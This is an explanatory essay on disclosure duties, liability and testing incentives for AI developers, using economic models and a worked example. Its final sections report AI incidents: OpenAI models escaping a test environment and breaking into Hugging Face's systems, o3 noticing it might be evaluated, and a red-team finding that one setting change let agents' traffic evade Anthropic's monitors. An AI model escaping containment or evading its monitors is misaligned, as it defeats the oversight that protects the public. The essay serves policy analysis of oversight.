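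A payment can make the deal acceptable again. If the developer pays 4 to compensate the public and 1 to cover the supervision, the public and the regulator both end up at 0, the same as under hold, and the developer keeps 1. Any total payment from 5 to 6 would work. A payment could not make unconditional release acceptable, because the developer would gain 10 and have to pay 20.

If the parties expect this payment from the start, the developer's expected payoff under the duty rises to 10(1 − p) + p = 10 − 9p. This is more than 7 − p for every p below 3/8, so the developer no longer has a reason to oppose the duty when p is between 1/3 and 3/8. However, the payment has to reach the people who bear the harm and be able to compensate them for it, which may be realistic for fraud but isn't for a deadly pandemic.

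Disagreement, by contrast, makes disclosure more popular. Hirshleifer describes a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces only $5 worth of knowledge about horses. The owners may still pay for it together, because each is convinced his own horse is fastest. In the worked example, suppose the regulator puts the chance of high danger at 0.3 and the developer puts it at 0.05. The developer expects 6.95 from safeguards and 9.5 under the duty, so it strongly favours disclosure. A member of the public who puts the chance at 0.6 expects −0.8 from safeguards and 2.4 under the duty, and also favours disclosure. Both expect the evidence to support their own estimate, although at least one of the estimates is wrong.

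### Agreeing on a rule before or after disclosure

Suppose the parties meet before there is any evidence, know that the duty will later reveal the danger level, and can bind themselves to a rule. A rule sets a policy for a low-danger model and a policy for a high-danger one, so there are nine possible rules. At a chance of 0.3, five of them leave every party no worse off on average than under hold.

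| If low | If high | Developer | Public | Regulator | Acceptable after disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Safeguards | 8.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | No |
| Release | Hold | 7.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Safeguards | Safeguards | 6.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | No |
| Safeguards | Hold | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Hold | Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

If the parties wait until the evidence is disclosed, each policy has to be acceptable in the state where it applies. The two rules that allow safeguards for a high-danger model don't meet this requirement.

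The rule in the first row is the more serious loss, because every party prefers it to uniform safeguards. The developer expects 10 − 4p from it and 7 − p from uniform safeguards, so the rule is better for the developer unless high danger is certain. A legislature that needs the industry's support for a disclosure duty could therefore promise that a bad result will lead to safeguards instead of a ban. This promise leaves the public 1.2 and the regulator 1.5 worse off than the stricter rule in the second row. It has to be binding, like the offer of safeguards in the menu.

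Developers answer differently again if they are asked about the duty after testing their models. If the alternative is uniform safeguards, a developer with a low-danger model gains 3 from the stricter rule and supports the duty, while one with a high-danger model loses 6 and opposes it. Opposing the duty at this stage gives the regulator a clue about the developer's test results, so the developer has a reason to cite other grounds, such as cost or secrecy.

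### Why developers might disclose without a duty

A disclosure duty adds nothing if developers would reveal everything anyway, and there is a well-known argument that they would. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a monopolist who sells boxes of between 0 and 100 apples and knows how many are in each. The seller can be vague about the number but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards.

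If a seller says a box holds "at least six" apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A seller who says nothing must have an empty box, since anyone with even one apple would gain by mentioning it. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, and the seller does best by stating the exact number. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman wanted to know what a law requiring disclosure could add to a law against lying, and in this case it adds nothing.

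Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for what he calls persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. He mentions a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. In his sales model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer treats anything missing with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

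The same argument applies to the worked example if every developer has conclusive evidence. A developer with a low-danger model shows its evidence and gets 10 instead of 7. The regulator can infer that any silent developer has a high-danger model, so it holds that model back. The outcome is the same as under the disclosure duty.

### Why silence can still pay

Milgrom points out that his result assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Regulators of AI developers can rarely check such a statement. They often don't know which tests a company has run, and a company that says nothing may really have nothing to report.

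Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about facts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One explanation is that investors aren't sure whether the manager knows anything. Silence then no longer implies the worst possible news, so some managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) call this a "benefit of doubt".

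The worked example shows how much doubt is enough. Suppose that only a share t of developers have evidence, and that it is conclusive. Those with low-danger models disclose it. The silent group then consists of the developers without evidence, a share 1 − t of the total, and those hiding a high-danger result, a share 0.3t. High-danger models make up 0.3 of all models, and every one of them is in the silent group, so the chance that a silent developer's model is high-danger is

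0.3 / (1 − t + 0.3t) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7t).

The regulator allows safeguards as long as this chance is no more than 3/8, which means t ≤ 2/7. If a fifth of developers have evidence, the chance is 0.35, so the regulator still allows safeguards for developers that stay silent, and one that hides a high-danger result gets 6 instead of 0. If half have evidence, the chance is 0.46, and the regulator holds back the model of every developer that stays silent.

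A disclosure duty that everyone obeyed would help in both cases. When few developers have evidence, it protects the public by exposing those who are hiding a high-danger model. When many have evidence, the regulator is already holding those models back, along with the models of developers who don't know how dangerous theirs are. The duty then helps the uninformed developers, because their silence no longer looks suspicious. The regulator requires safeguards from them instead of holding their models back, which is worth 6.7 to each developer, 1.6 to the public and 0.6 to the regulator.

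Hidden evidence sometimes comes out later. The abstract of *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) describes one way to detect that a manager has withheld information. If investors learn bad news from another source and the manager then releases figures that are less bad than they feared, he probably had those figures all along. A regulator could watch for the same pattern. If an outside tester publishes an alarming result and the developer replies within a day with a milder one, the developer had probably run the test already.

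Disclosure can also hurt a developer, for instance by revealing trade secrets to rivals. If the regulator requires safeguards for silent developers, a developer with a low-danger model gains only 3 by proving that its model is low-danger, so it stays silent if the loss from disclosure is greater than that. The silent group is then no more dangerous than average, and safeguards remain the right response to silence. But if the loss is between 3 and 10, there is a second stable outcome. Suppose the regulator announces that it will hold back every silent model. Developers with low-danger models will then disclose to avoid getting nothing, only developers with high-danger models will stay silent, and the regulator will be right to hold them back. Which outcome occurs depends on what developers expect the regulator to infer from silence. The second outcome is possible only if nearly all developers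 have evidence to show.

A regulator may also lack the time to read everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the seller shows the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes the other facts are no better than the worst one he saw. But he still decides with less information than the seller has. A regulator with few staff would be in this position if companies could choose which test reports to send.

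A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. A result showing that a model is highly capable might please investors and alarm a regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) compares this to a politician who is unsure whether voters would admire a high income or resent it. It explains that this uncertainty alone cannot stop unravelling, because those who expect to gain most from disclosure will still disclose, and the audience can still draw conclusions about the rest.

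Finally, unravelling needs an audience sceptical enough to treat silence as a bad sign. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose AI systems whose quality they can't see. Participants completed tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each of ten rounds they could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems. With no information about quality, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. A developer with a poor product would therefore lose less by staying silent than the theory predicts.

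Showing participants each system's accuracy score, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. When bad systems were common, even participants who saw both measures delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating them all. Erlei and colleagues suggest that aversion to risk may be one reason. If so, the public might reject a release that it should accept under the simple calculation. But the experimenters decided what to disclose, so the study does not directly show what companies would reveal, and a trained regulator may be more sceptical than the participants were.

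### What happens with a different fallback

The results so far depend on the fallback being hold. The law could instead set the fallback to safeguards or to release, which gives the developer 10 without any agreement. The table shows the set of acceptable policies under each fallback.

| Fallback | Chance of high danger is 0.3 | Low danger disclosed | High danger disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Safeguards, hold | Release, safeguards, hold | Hold |
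| Safeguards | Safeguards | Release, safeguards | Safeguards |
| Release | Release | Release | Release |

When safeguards are the fallback, disclosure can only help. If the model is low-danger, all three parties agree to lift the safeguards. If it is high-danger, the developer blocks a hold, the others block release, and the safeguards stay in place. The Hirshleifer effect disappears because the safeguards no longer need anyone's agreement. The developer's expected payoff is 8.8 and the public's is 3.0. The public's would be 4.2 if hold were the fallback, so the public accepts weaker protection from high-danger models in exchange for the developer's cooperation.

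When release is the fallback, disclosure doesn't change the acceptable set, because the public learns that a model is dangerous but has nothing to offer the developer in return for accepting restrictions. Disclosure can change the set if the public can pay. For a model known to be high-danger, safeguards lower the developer's payoff by 4 and raise the regulator's by 15, from −20 to −5, so any payment between 4 and 15 would make safeguards acceptable to everyone. Before disclosure, no payment would work, because the developer would need 3.3 to accept safeguards and the regulator's payoff would rise by only 2.4. Disclosure therefore widens the set for high-danger models when release is the fallback and the public can pay, whereas it widens the set for low-danger models when hold is the fallback.

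Paying companies to restrain dangerous models would be a poor policy because it would reward them for building such models. A legislature can instead change the fallback by law, without the developer's consent. Where companies are free to release their models, the main value of a disclosure duty may be that it gives legislators a reason to pass such a law.

### Rules that developers prefer to no rule

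The worked example has only one developer, which never gains from a restriction if it would otherwise be free to release. But when two companies build a product together, each may welcome a rule that binds the other.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses an upstream company that builds a general-purpose model and a downstream company that adapts it for a particular use. Each can invest in safety, customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. The results below assume that the companies split the revenue equally.

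| Minimum safety | Safety added upstream | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49, downstream only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 upstream, 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company invests too little because the other takes half of the extra revenue. They could promise each other to invest more, but the downstream company chooses its investment last and would gain by breaking its promise. Minimum standards for both companies enforce that promise, so both earn more and the product is safer. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

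A weak rule for the downstream company alone makes the product slightly less safe than no rule. The upstream company stops investing because it knows the law will force the other company to make up most of the difference. The downstream company's profit almost vanishes, so it would prefer no rule to this one. Some weak downstream rule provably has this effect in every version of the simple model in which both companies get a share of the revenue.

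A related model deals with openness, meaning how much of a model a company makes available to others, which can include its weights, code and training data. In Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, the regulator sets a threshold for openness, θ, between 0 and 1, and a penalty for models that fall below it. The upstream company complies, instead of staying closed, if the penalty is at least

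θ × [a₀ + (δ − ε − c) × a₁].

Here a₀ is the model's performance before the downstream company adapts it and a₁ its performance afterwards. The upstream company has to document and release the model, which costs more the better the model is, and it gives up part of its revenue share, δ. In return it gains reputation, ε, and saves on the cost of running the model for customers, c.

If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the upstream company keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off and the model no more open. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the upstream company withdraws the model. Between these two cases, Qiu and colleagues identify combinations of threshold and penalty that increase openness, performance and both companies' profits. The penalty makes staying closed less attractive. When the upstream company opens the model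 further, the downstream company can improve it, and the upstream company bargains for a larger share of the revenue.

Rules that benefit both companies exist only if the original model is weak. In an example with a starting performance of 0.1, the companies earn 0.047 and 0.049 without regulation, and a range of rules raises both amounts. With a starting performance of 1, they earn about 0.49 each, and a higher threshold helps the downstream company but hurts the upstream one. A leading developer already earns a lot from a closed model, so it is unlikely to welcome such a rule.

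Neither model includes hidden information or gives the public a payoff, so a rule that both companies prefer might still fail the public's participation condition. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider the safety risks of more capable models. The two models are stronger evidence that developers can have selfish reasons to accept regulation than that any particular rule is in the acceptable set.

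### Finding an acceptable policy from yes-or-no answers

The calculations above assume that someone knows everyone's payoffs. A real regulator is more likely to have a list of options and a group of people who can say whether they would accept each one. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) shows how to use only these answers to find an option that everyone accepts, or prove that there is none.

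Options can be mixed. For example, a company might send 90% of its users' queries to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one. Each party has a minimum standard, such as the system already in use, and accepts a mixture if its expected value to that party meets the standard. This standard plays the same role as the fallback.

| Party | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum standard | Value of the mixture |
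|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

In this example, each option on its own is unacceptable to at least one of the three parties, but all three accept a mixture of 25% option 1, 60% option 2 and 15% option 3. Someone who tested the options only one at a time would wrongly conclude that no agreement was possible.

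The method first proposes a mixture to each party. If a party refuses, the method finds the boundary between the mixtures that party accepts and those it rejects. To find a point on this boundary, it combines an option the party accepts with one it rejects, and repeatedly halves the range of proportions within which the party's answer changes. Because each party's valuation is a simple average, a few such points determine its whole boundary. The method then proposes a mixture that satisfies every boundary found so far, and continues until everyone agrees or the boundaries rule out every mixture.

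In the worked example at a chance of 0.3, the regulator would refuse to give half the users unconditional access and the other half access with safeguards, because it would expect −0.6. It would accept unconditional access for at most a quarter of users, where it would expect exactly 0. The public would accept up to 47%, so the regulator's limit applies. This calculation assumes that the harm is proportional to the number of users. If a single user with unconditional access could cause the whole loss of 20, mixing the two policies would protect nobody.

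Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of parties, since any of them could be the one who objects. When there are very many parties, their randomised version works out the boundaries of only a small fraction of them. Settling for the option that most parties accept would be harder in one respect, because finding it is NP-hard even with complete knowledge of everyone's payoffs, so no known method is fast in every case.

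When a proof shows that no mixture is acceptable, the regulator should change the options instead of continuing to negotiate. In the worked example, once the evidence shows that a model is high-danger, the search would find only "hold". If the regulator added "safeguards with a payment of 5" to the list, the search would find an option that all three parties accept and the developer prefers.

The method relies on honest answers. A developer that expects a better offer might refuse one it finds acceptable, and the method would then put the boundary in the wrong place. The answers also depend on what people know at the time. A regulator that collected them before a disclosure would need to ask again afterwards, because the public's answer about safeguards would change from yes to no if the model proved to be high-danger.

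## Making disclosure truthful without discouraging tests

A disclosure duty covers only what a developer already knows, so it can discourage the developer from learning more. In the worked example, suppose the developer initially knows no more than anyone else, but can buy a test that shows for certain whether its model is low-danger or high-danger. If it doesn't test, the regulator requires safeguards, and the developer gets 6.7 on average. If it tests and has to report the result, it can release a low-danger model but must hold a high-danger one, and it gets 7.0 on average. The test is therefore worth only 0.3 to the developer, so it will skip any test that costs more, even though the regulator would gain 3.6 from the result.

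Now suppose the developer is allowed to hide a bad result, and the regulator still responds to silence with safeguards. A high-danger model then earns the developer 6 instead of 0, so the expected payoff from testing is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and the test is now worth 2.1 to the developer. If the test costs 1, the developer will buy it only if it can hide a bad result.

### Firms that can choose not to look

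Polinsky and Shavell (2006) modeled this worry in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm is a monopolist whose product may harm its customers. The firm doesn't know how much harm, h, the product does, but it can pay to find out, at a price that differs from firm to firm. Customers subtract the harm they expect from what they are willing to pay, and they can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested.

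Take first the case where firms are not liable for harm. Let π(h) be a firm's profit when customers believe the harm is h. Under a disclosure duty, customers assume that a silent firm has not tested, so they expect the average harm, h̄. Information is then worth

E[π(h)] − π(h̄)

to the firm. If disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect a silent firm of hiding something and expect a higher level of harm, s. A firm that has tested reports any result below s and hides the rest, so information is worth

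E[max(π(h) − π(s), 0)].

Firms always gain more from testing when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, so more of them test. A firm that tests benefits from being able to hide bad results, while customers distrust the silence of a firm that hasn't tested, which leaves it worse off.

Two of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples show that either rule can be better for society. In both examples, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, the harm is either 4 or 6, and testing costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

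| Chance that the harm is 4 | Disclosure | Value of testing to a firm | Firms that test | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mandatory | 0.22 | Half | 0.79 |
| 80% | Voluntary | 0.53 | Half | 0.70 |
| 25% | Mandatory | 0.175 | None | 0.15 |
| 25% | Voluntary | 0.218 | Half | 0.163 |

When the harm is probably low, the same firms test under mandatory and voluntary disclosure, and the mandatory rule gives customers better information. When the harm is probably high, the mandatory rule stops all testing, so most customers never learn which products are safe enough to buy. Voluntary disclosure is slightly better in that case. The examples prove that either rule can be better, but not how often each one is.

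The same holds in the worked example. Suppose only a fifth of developers can afford a test, few enough that the regulator still allows safeguards for silent ones. If the test costs 0.2, those developers buy it with or without a duty to disclose the result, and the regulator's expected payoff is 1.32 with the duty and 1.02 without it. If the test costs 1, they buy it only when they can hide a bad result, and the regulator's expected payoff is 0.6 with the duty and 1.02 without it. The public ranks the two rules the same way as the regulator in both cases.

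### What liability changes

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, every firm meets that standard to avoid paying, so the results are the same as with no liability.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers know they will be fully compensated, so the level of harm doesn't affect what they will pay. Disclosing test results therefore neither helps nor hurts the firm, and the mandatory and voluntary disclosure rules become equivalent. The firm still has a reason to test, because it must pay for the harm and needs to know its costs to set a price.

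Suppose the developer in the worked example had to repay the public's losses in full and could choose its own policy. With a high-danger model, it would get 10 − 20 = −10 from release and 6 − 4 = 2 from safeguards, so it would choose safeguards. A developer that tests expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, while one that uses safeguards without testing expects 5.5. The test is therefore worth 2.1 to the developer, whether or not anyone else sees the result.

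Polinsky and Shavell add that customers can sometimes protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals. A strictly liable firm then wants to publish even bad news, because informed customers have fewer accidents and the firm pays less in damages. A developer strictly liable for harm caused by its chatbot's medical advice would have a similar reason to tell users where the advice is unreliable.

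All this depends on full compensation, which no company could provide after a catastrophe. It also helps if testing gives a clear answer. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) reviews earlier work on this point, including a study which found that strict liability leads firms to gather information and prevents harm when they can buy conclusive evidence at a fixed cost. Friehe and Schulte (2017), in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, found inefficiencies when a firm's search may not produce definitive evidence, as is usually the case with tests of AI models.

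Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the harm falls on customers. Much of the harm from AI would fall on other people, and customers may not pay more for a model that is less dangerous to strangers. Without liability, a developer's reward for a good test result would then have to come from the regulator.

### Making it worth a developer's while to test

A government can require the test, pay for it, treat untested models worse than tested ones, or promise to be lenient about bad results. The table compares these remedies in the worked example, assuming a test costs 1 and the developer has to report what it finds. The last column shows what happens if the developer can test in secret before approaching the regulator.

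| Remedy | Developer | Public | Regulator | Does hiding a bad result pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so no test | 6.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Duty to test | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Not if the regulator sees the test |
| Subsidy of 0.7, paid by the regulator | 6.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Hold every untested model | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | No |
| Fee of 3.6 for untested models | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Safeguards, not a hold, after a bad result | 7.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | No |

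In this example, a duty to test gives the public and the regulator everything they want, but only because the test is cheap. Polinsky and Shavell leave such a duty out of their analysis because a government that can't observe a firm's testing costs can't tell which firms should test. If the test cost one developer 8, the duty would lead it to abandon the model, and the public would lose the expected benefit of 1.6 from safeguards.

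The test costs 1 and is worth 0.3 to the developer, so the subsidy must be at least 0.7. That is well below the 3.6 that the result is worth to the regulator. But the subsidy also goes to developers that would have tested anyway. And a developer that can test in secret would still prefer to, because it expects 8.8 − 1 = 7.8 if it hides bad results and only 6.7 if it takes the subsidy and reports them.

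If the regulator holds every untested model, developers have no reason to hide a bad result, because they gain nothing by staying silent. But this rule makes a test worth 7.0 to the developer, so developers will buy tests that cost far more than the information is worth. The regulator also may not follow the rule, because it expects 0.6 from safeguards on an untested model and 0 from a hold. The rule therefore probably has to be in a law that the regulator can't waive.

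A fee for leaving a model untested is more flexible. Between them, the developer and the regulator gain 0.3 + 3.6 = 3.9 from a test, counting the public's benefit once. A fee of 3.6 makes developers test whenever the cost is below 3.9, and the government doesn't need to know the cost. A developer facing a cost of 8 pays the fee and uses safeguards. But a developer hiding a bad result can also pay 3.6, claim to have run no tests, and keep 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 from safeguards. The fee would have to be 6 to prevent this, and developers would then spend up to 6.3 on a test worth 3.9.

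Leniency requires no payment and gives developers no reason to hide their results, because a developer with a high-danger model faces safeguards whether or not it reports. The drawback is that the public and the regulator have to live with high-danger models under safeguards, though they are still better off than if nobody tested.

I'd expect the right choice to depend mainly on whether a government can catch hidden tests.

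Polinsky and Shavell assume that a state can uncover hidden test results at least some of the time, because it can issue subpoenas and make employees testify under oath. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) shows that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the search for information. In the worked example, suppose the regulator still requires safeguards when the developer reports nothing, and discovers a hidden bad result with probability d. Testing is then worth 2.1 − 1.8d to the developer, so a test that costs 1 is worth buying only if d is below about 0.61.

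Figueroa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, investigating harm takes resources away from product development, and the regulator can act only once the product is on sale. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows products that nobody has investigated, so evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans uninvestigated products. A firm could escape the ban by showing how harmful its product is, but the fine would take all its profit. Rules that lead the regulator to the best decisions after launch therefore give firms no reason to investigate before launch. To change that, a legislature has to let the regulator ban uninvestigated products even when the expected harm is small, or limit the fine when the expected harm is large.

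They have in mind products that a firm can't easily alter, such as asbestos. Their analysis leaves out a reason for AI developers to test, which is that a developer can often retrain a model if it finds a fault. But when firms race for the market, each investigates less than a monopolist would, although together they may investigate more.

### When secret testing helps both sides

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that letting a company test in secret can help a regulator even when tests are free. In the model, both want to withdraw an unsafe product, but the regulator requires a higher chance that the product is safe than the company does. The company can keep testing until a deadline. A test may settle whether the product is safe, and a lack of clear results is weak evidence that it is unsafe.

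A hypothetical example shows why secrecy can help. Of 100 products, 80 are safe. The regulator will keep a product on the market only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe, while the company's threshold is 20%. Further testing would prove 72 products safe and 10 unsafe. Results for the other 18 would be unclear, and only 8 of those (44%) are safe. The regulator would withdraw all 18, while the company would keep them on the market.

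If the regulator sees every result, the company stops testing, because continuing would remove all 20 unsafe products but also 8 safe ones. A company with a 20% standard values keeping one safe product as much as removing four unsafe ones, so it would lose more than it gained. If the company can test in secret, it keeps testing, withdraws the 10 products it has proved unsafe and says nothing about the rest. The regulator can work out that 80 of the remaining 90 products (89%) are safe, so it leaves them on sale. Both sides benefit because ten unsafe products are removed and no safe ones are.

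Secret testing no longer helps the regulator if the company's standard is closer to the regulator's. A company with a 40% standard would test in public, because it considers keeping a safe product only one and a half times as important as removing an unsafe one. The regulator would then get all 20 unsafe products withdrawn. Herresthal proves that, in the equilibrium the company prefers, secret testing makes both sides strictly better off only if their standards are far apart and the regulator initially leans towards keeping the product.

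When those conditions hold, the regulator can do better still by seeing the company's results some of the time. If the company's standard is 20%, the regulator could see them up to about 45% of the time without causing the company to stop testing.

This argument holds only if the company would voluntarily withdraw a sufficiently dangerous product. The developer in the worked example wouldn't, because it earns 10 from release in either case. Herresthal notes that secrecy makes no difference in her model with a company like that. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that real developers have limits of their own, but it doesn't show how close those limits are to a regulator's.

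### Six million withheld reports

The best evidence on how an industry reacts to forced publication of bad news comes from medical devices. Manufacturers in the United States must report deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally publishes the reports. From 1999 the FDA let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead, and did not publish them. Few people outside the companies knew about the programme, and even a former FDA deputy commissioner did not. A news investigation revealed it in March 2019. In June the FDA ended it and released 6 million reports covering 102 product markets.

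Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, find that the rate of innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. According to an earlier draft under the same title (Cunningham and Kao, 2025), they counted applications to sell new devices and compared the change in markets that had hidden reports with the change in markets that had none.

Companies might have submitted fewer applications because they could no longer hide their own failures, or because they had learned about their competitors' failures. Kao and Cunningham attribute the fall mainly to the second cause. The timing reported in the earlier draft supports this. Applications fell after the full release in 2019, not while the FDA was winding the programme down and companies were already losing the ability to withhold reports. Applications also fell in technologically related markets that had no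 hidden reports of their own. The decline was smaller in markets without close substitutes.

The devices companies did introduce were safer and of higher quality, so the 17% fall in new products does not measure the loss to patients. Companies may have been right to abandon some of the missing devices. The 2026 version describes the new devices as more incremental, whereas the earlier draft called them more novel and put the fall in innovation at 19%. The finding about novelty therefore looks less secure than the others.

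AI regulators can learn more from the study about publication than about testing. Device makers had to report to the FDA throughout, and the change was in who could read the reports. The study also didn't measure whether companies tested less. The reports described injuries to patients, while a disclosure duty for AI would also cover tests run before release. Releasing twenty years of reports at once is also a bigger shock than publishing them steadily. If the result about competitors applies to AI, publishing one developer's bad results could make other developers cautious about similar models. Leading AI models are fairly close substitutes, which suggests the effect could be large, but nobody has measured it.

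### Who chooses the tests

A duty to test achieves little if the developer can choose a weak test. The test described earlier, which flags 40% of high-danger models and 30% of low-danger ones, would satisfy a loosely written duty but never change the regulator's decision. A developer could run it, report truthfully and keep the same safeguards whatever the result.

The regulator can choose the test, but its choice affects what developers volunteer. Lichtig and Mass's *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (2024) studies a decision-maker who can run a limited test of her own, which the other party sees before deciding what to disclose. The best test has a random element, although the most informative one would not, because uncertainty about the standard encourages disclosure.

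*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the timing of outside reviews. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may invite them when it expects a good report. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which are normal in nuclear safeguards and food hygiene, show more of a company's ordinary behaviour, but they are expensive when evaluators need vetting and special computers. The paper favours evaluators who are always on site, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

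### What evaluators need to see

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models through the same kind of connection that customers use, often shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught this incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. A finished model may also show no trace of behaviour that was visible during training. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later.

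They therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own safety staff. The evaluators need to test internal systems directly, question employees and read internal records, so they can check each source against the others. The company should provide any further information they ask for or give a specific reason for refusing.

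METR did the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The staff member found that changing a single setting made the agents' traffic appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitors missed it. METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to find this. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day.

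Limited access hampered the second assessment. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in July and August. They had planned to spend two days there and needed six. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

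With closer access, evaluators may see trade secrets, employees may talk less freely around them, and evaluators who spend months in a company may grow too friendly with it. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned computers, limits on what evaluators can take away, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor. Senior bank examiners in the United States have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Stricter rules would be hard to apply to AI because so few people have the necessary skills.

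### Who controls the report

Outsiders get little use from an evaluator's findings if the developer can suppress them. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluator would say whether the missing material affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also consider letting a developer block a report. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would hide the results that matter most. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

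The two leading American developers have since agreed to different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

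OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing, as its chief executive promised | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
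| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six staff to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training and internal use. Apollo Research also obtained the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers should be able to judge how much to trust a reassuring report.

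In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also says the agreements fall short of the promise. Negotiating the scope with evaluators affects a developer's incentive to test because it lets the developer exclude some questions. Anthropic's terms leave it less room to do this, but it gives only one organisation the deepest access, whereas OpenAI has brought in four with different skills.

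Even a narrow right to redact can remove a lot of useful information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting developers withhold commercially sensitive information, but the most informative evidence about a model or research programme is often commercially sensitive. The public saw the conclusions of METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not most of the evidence behind them.

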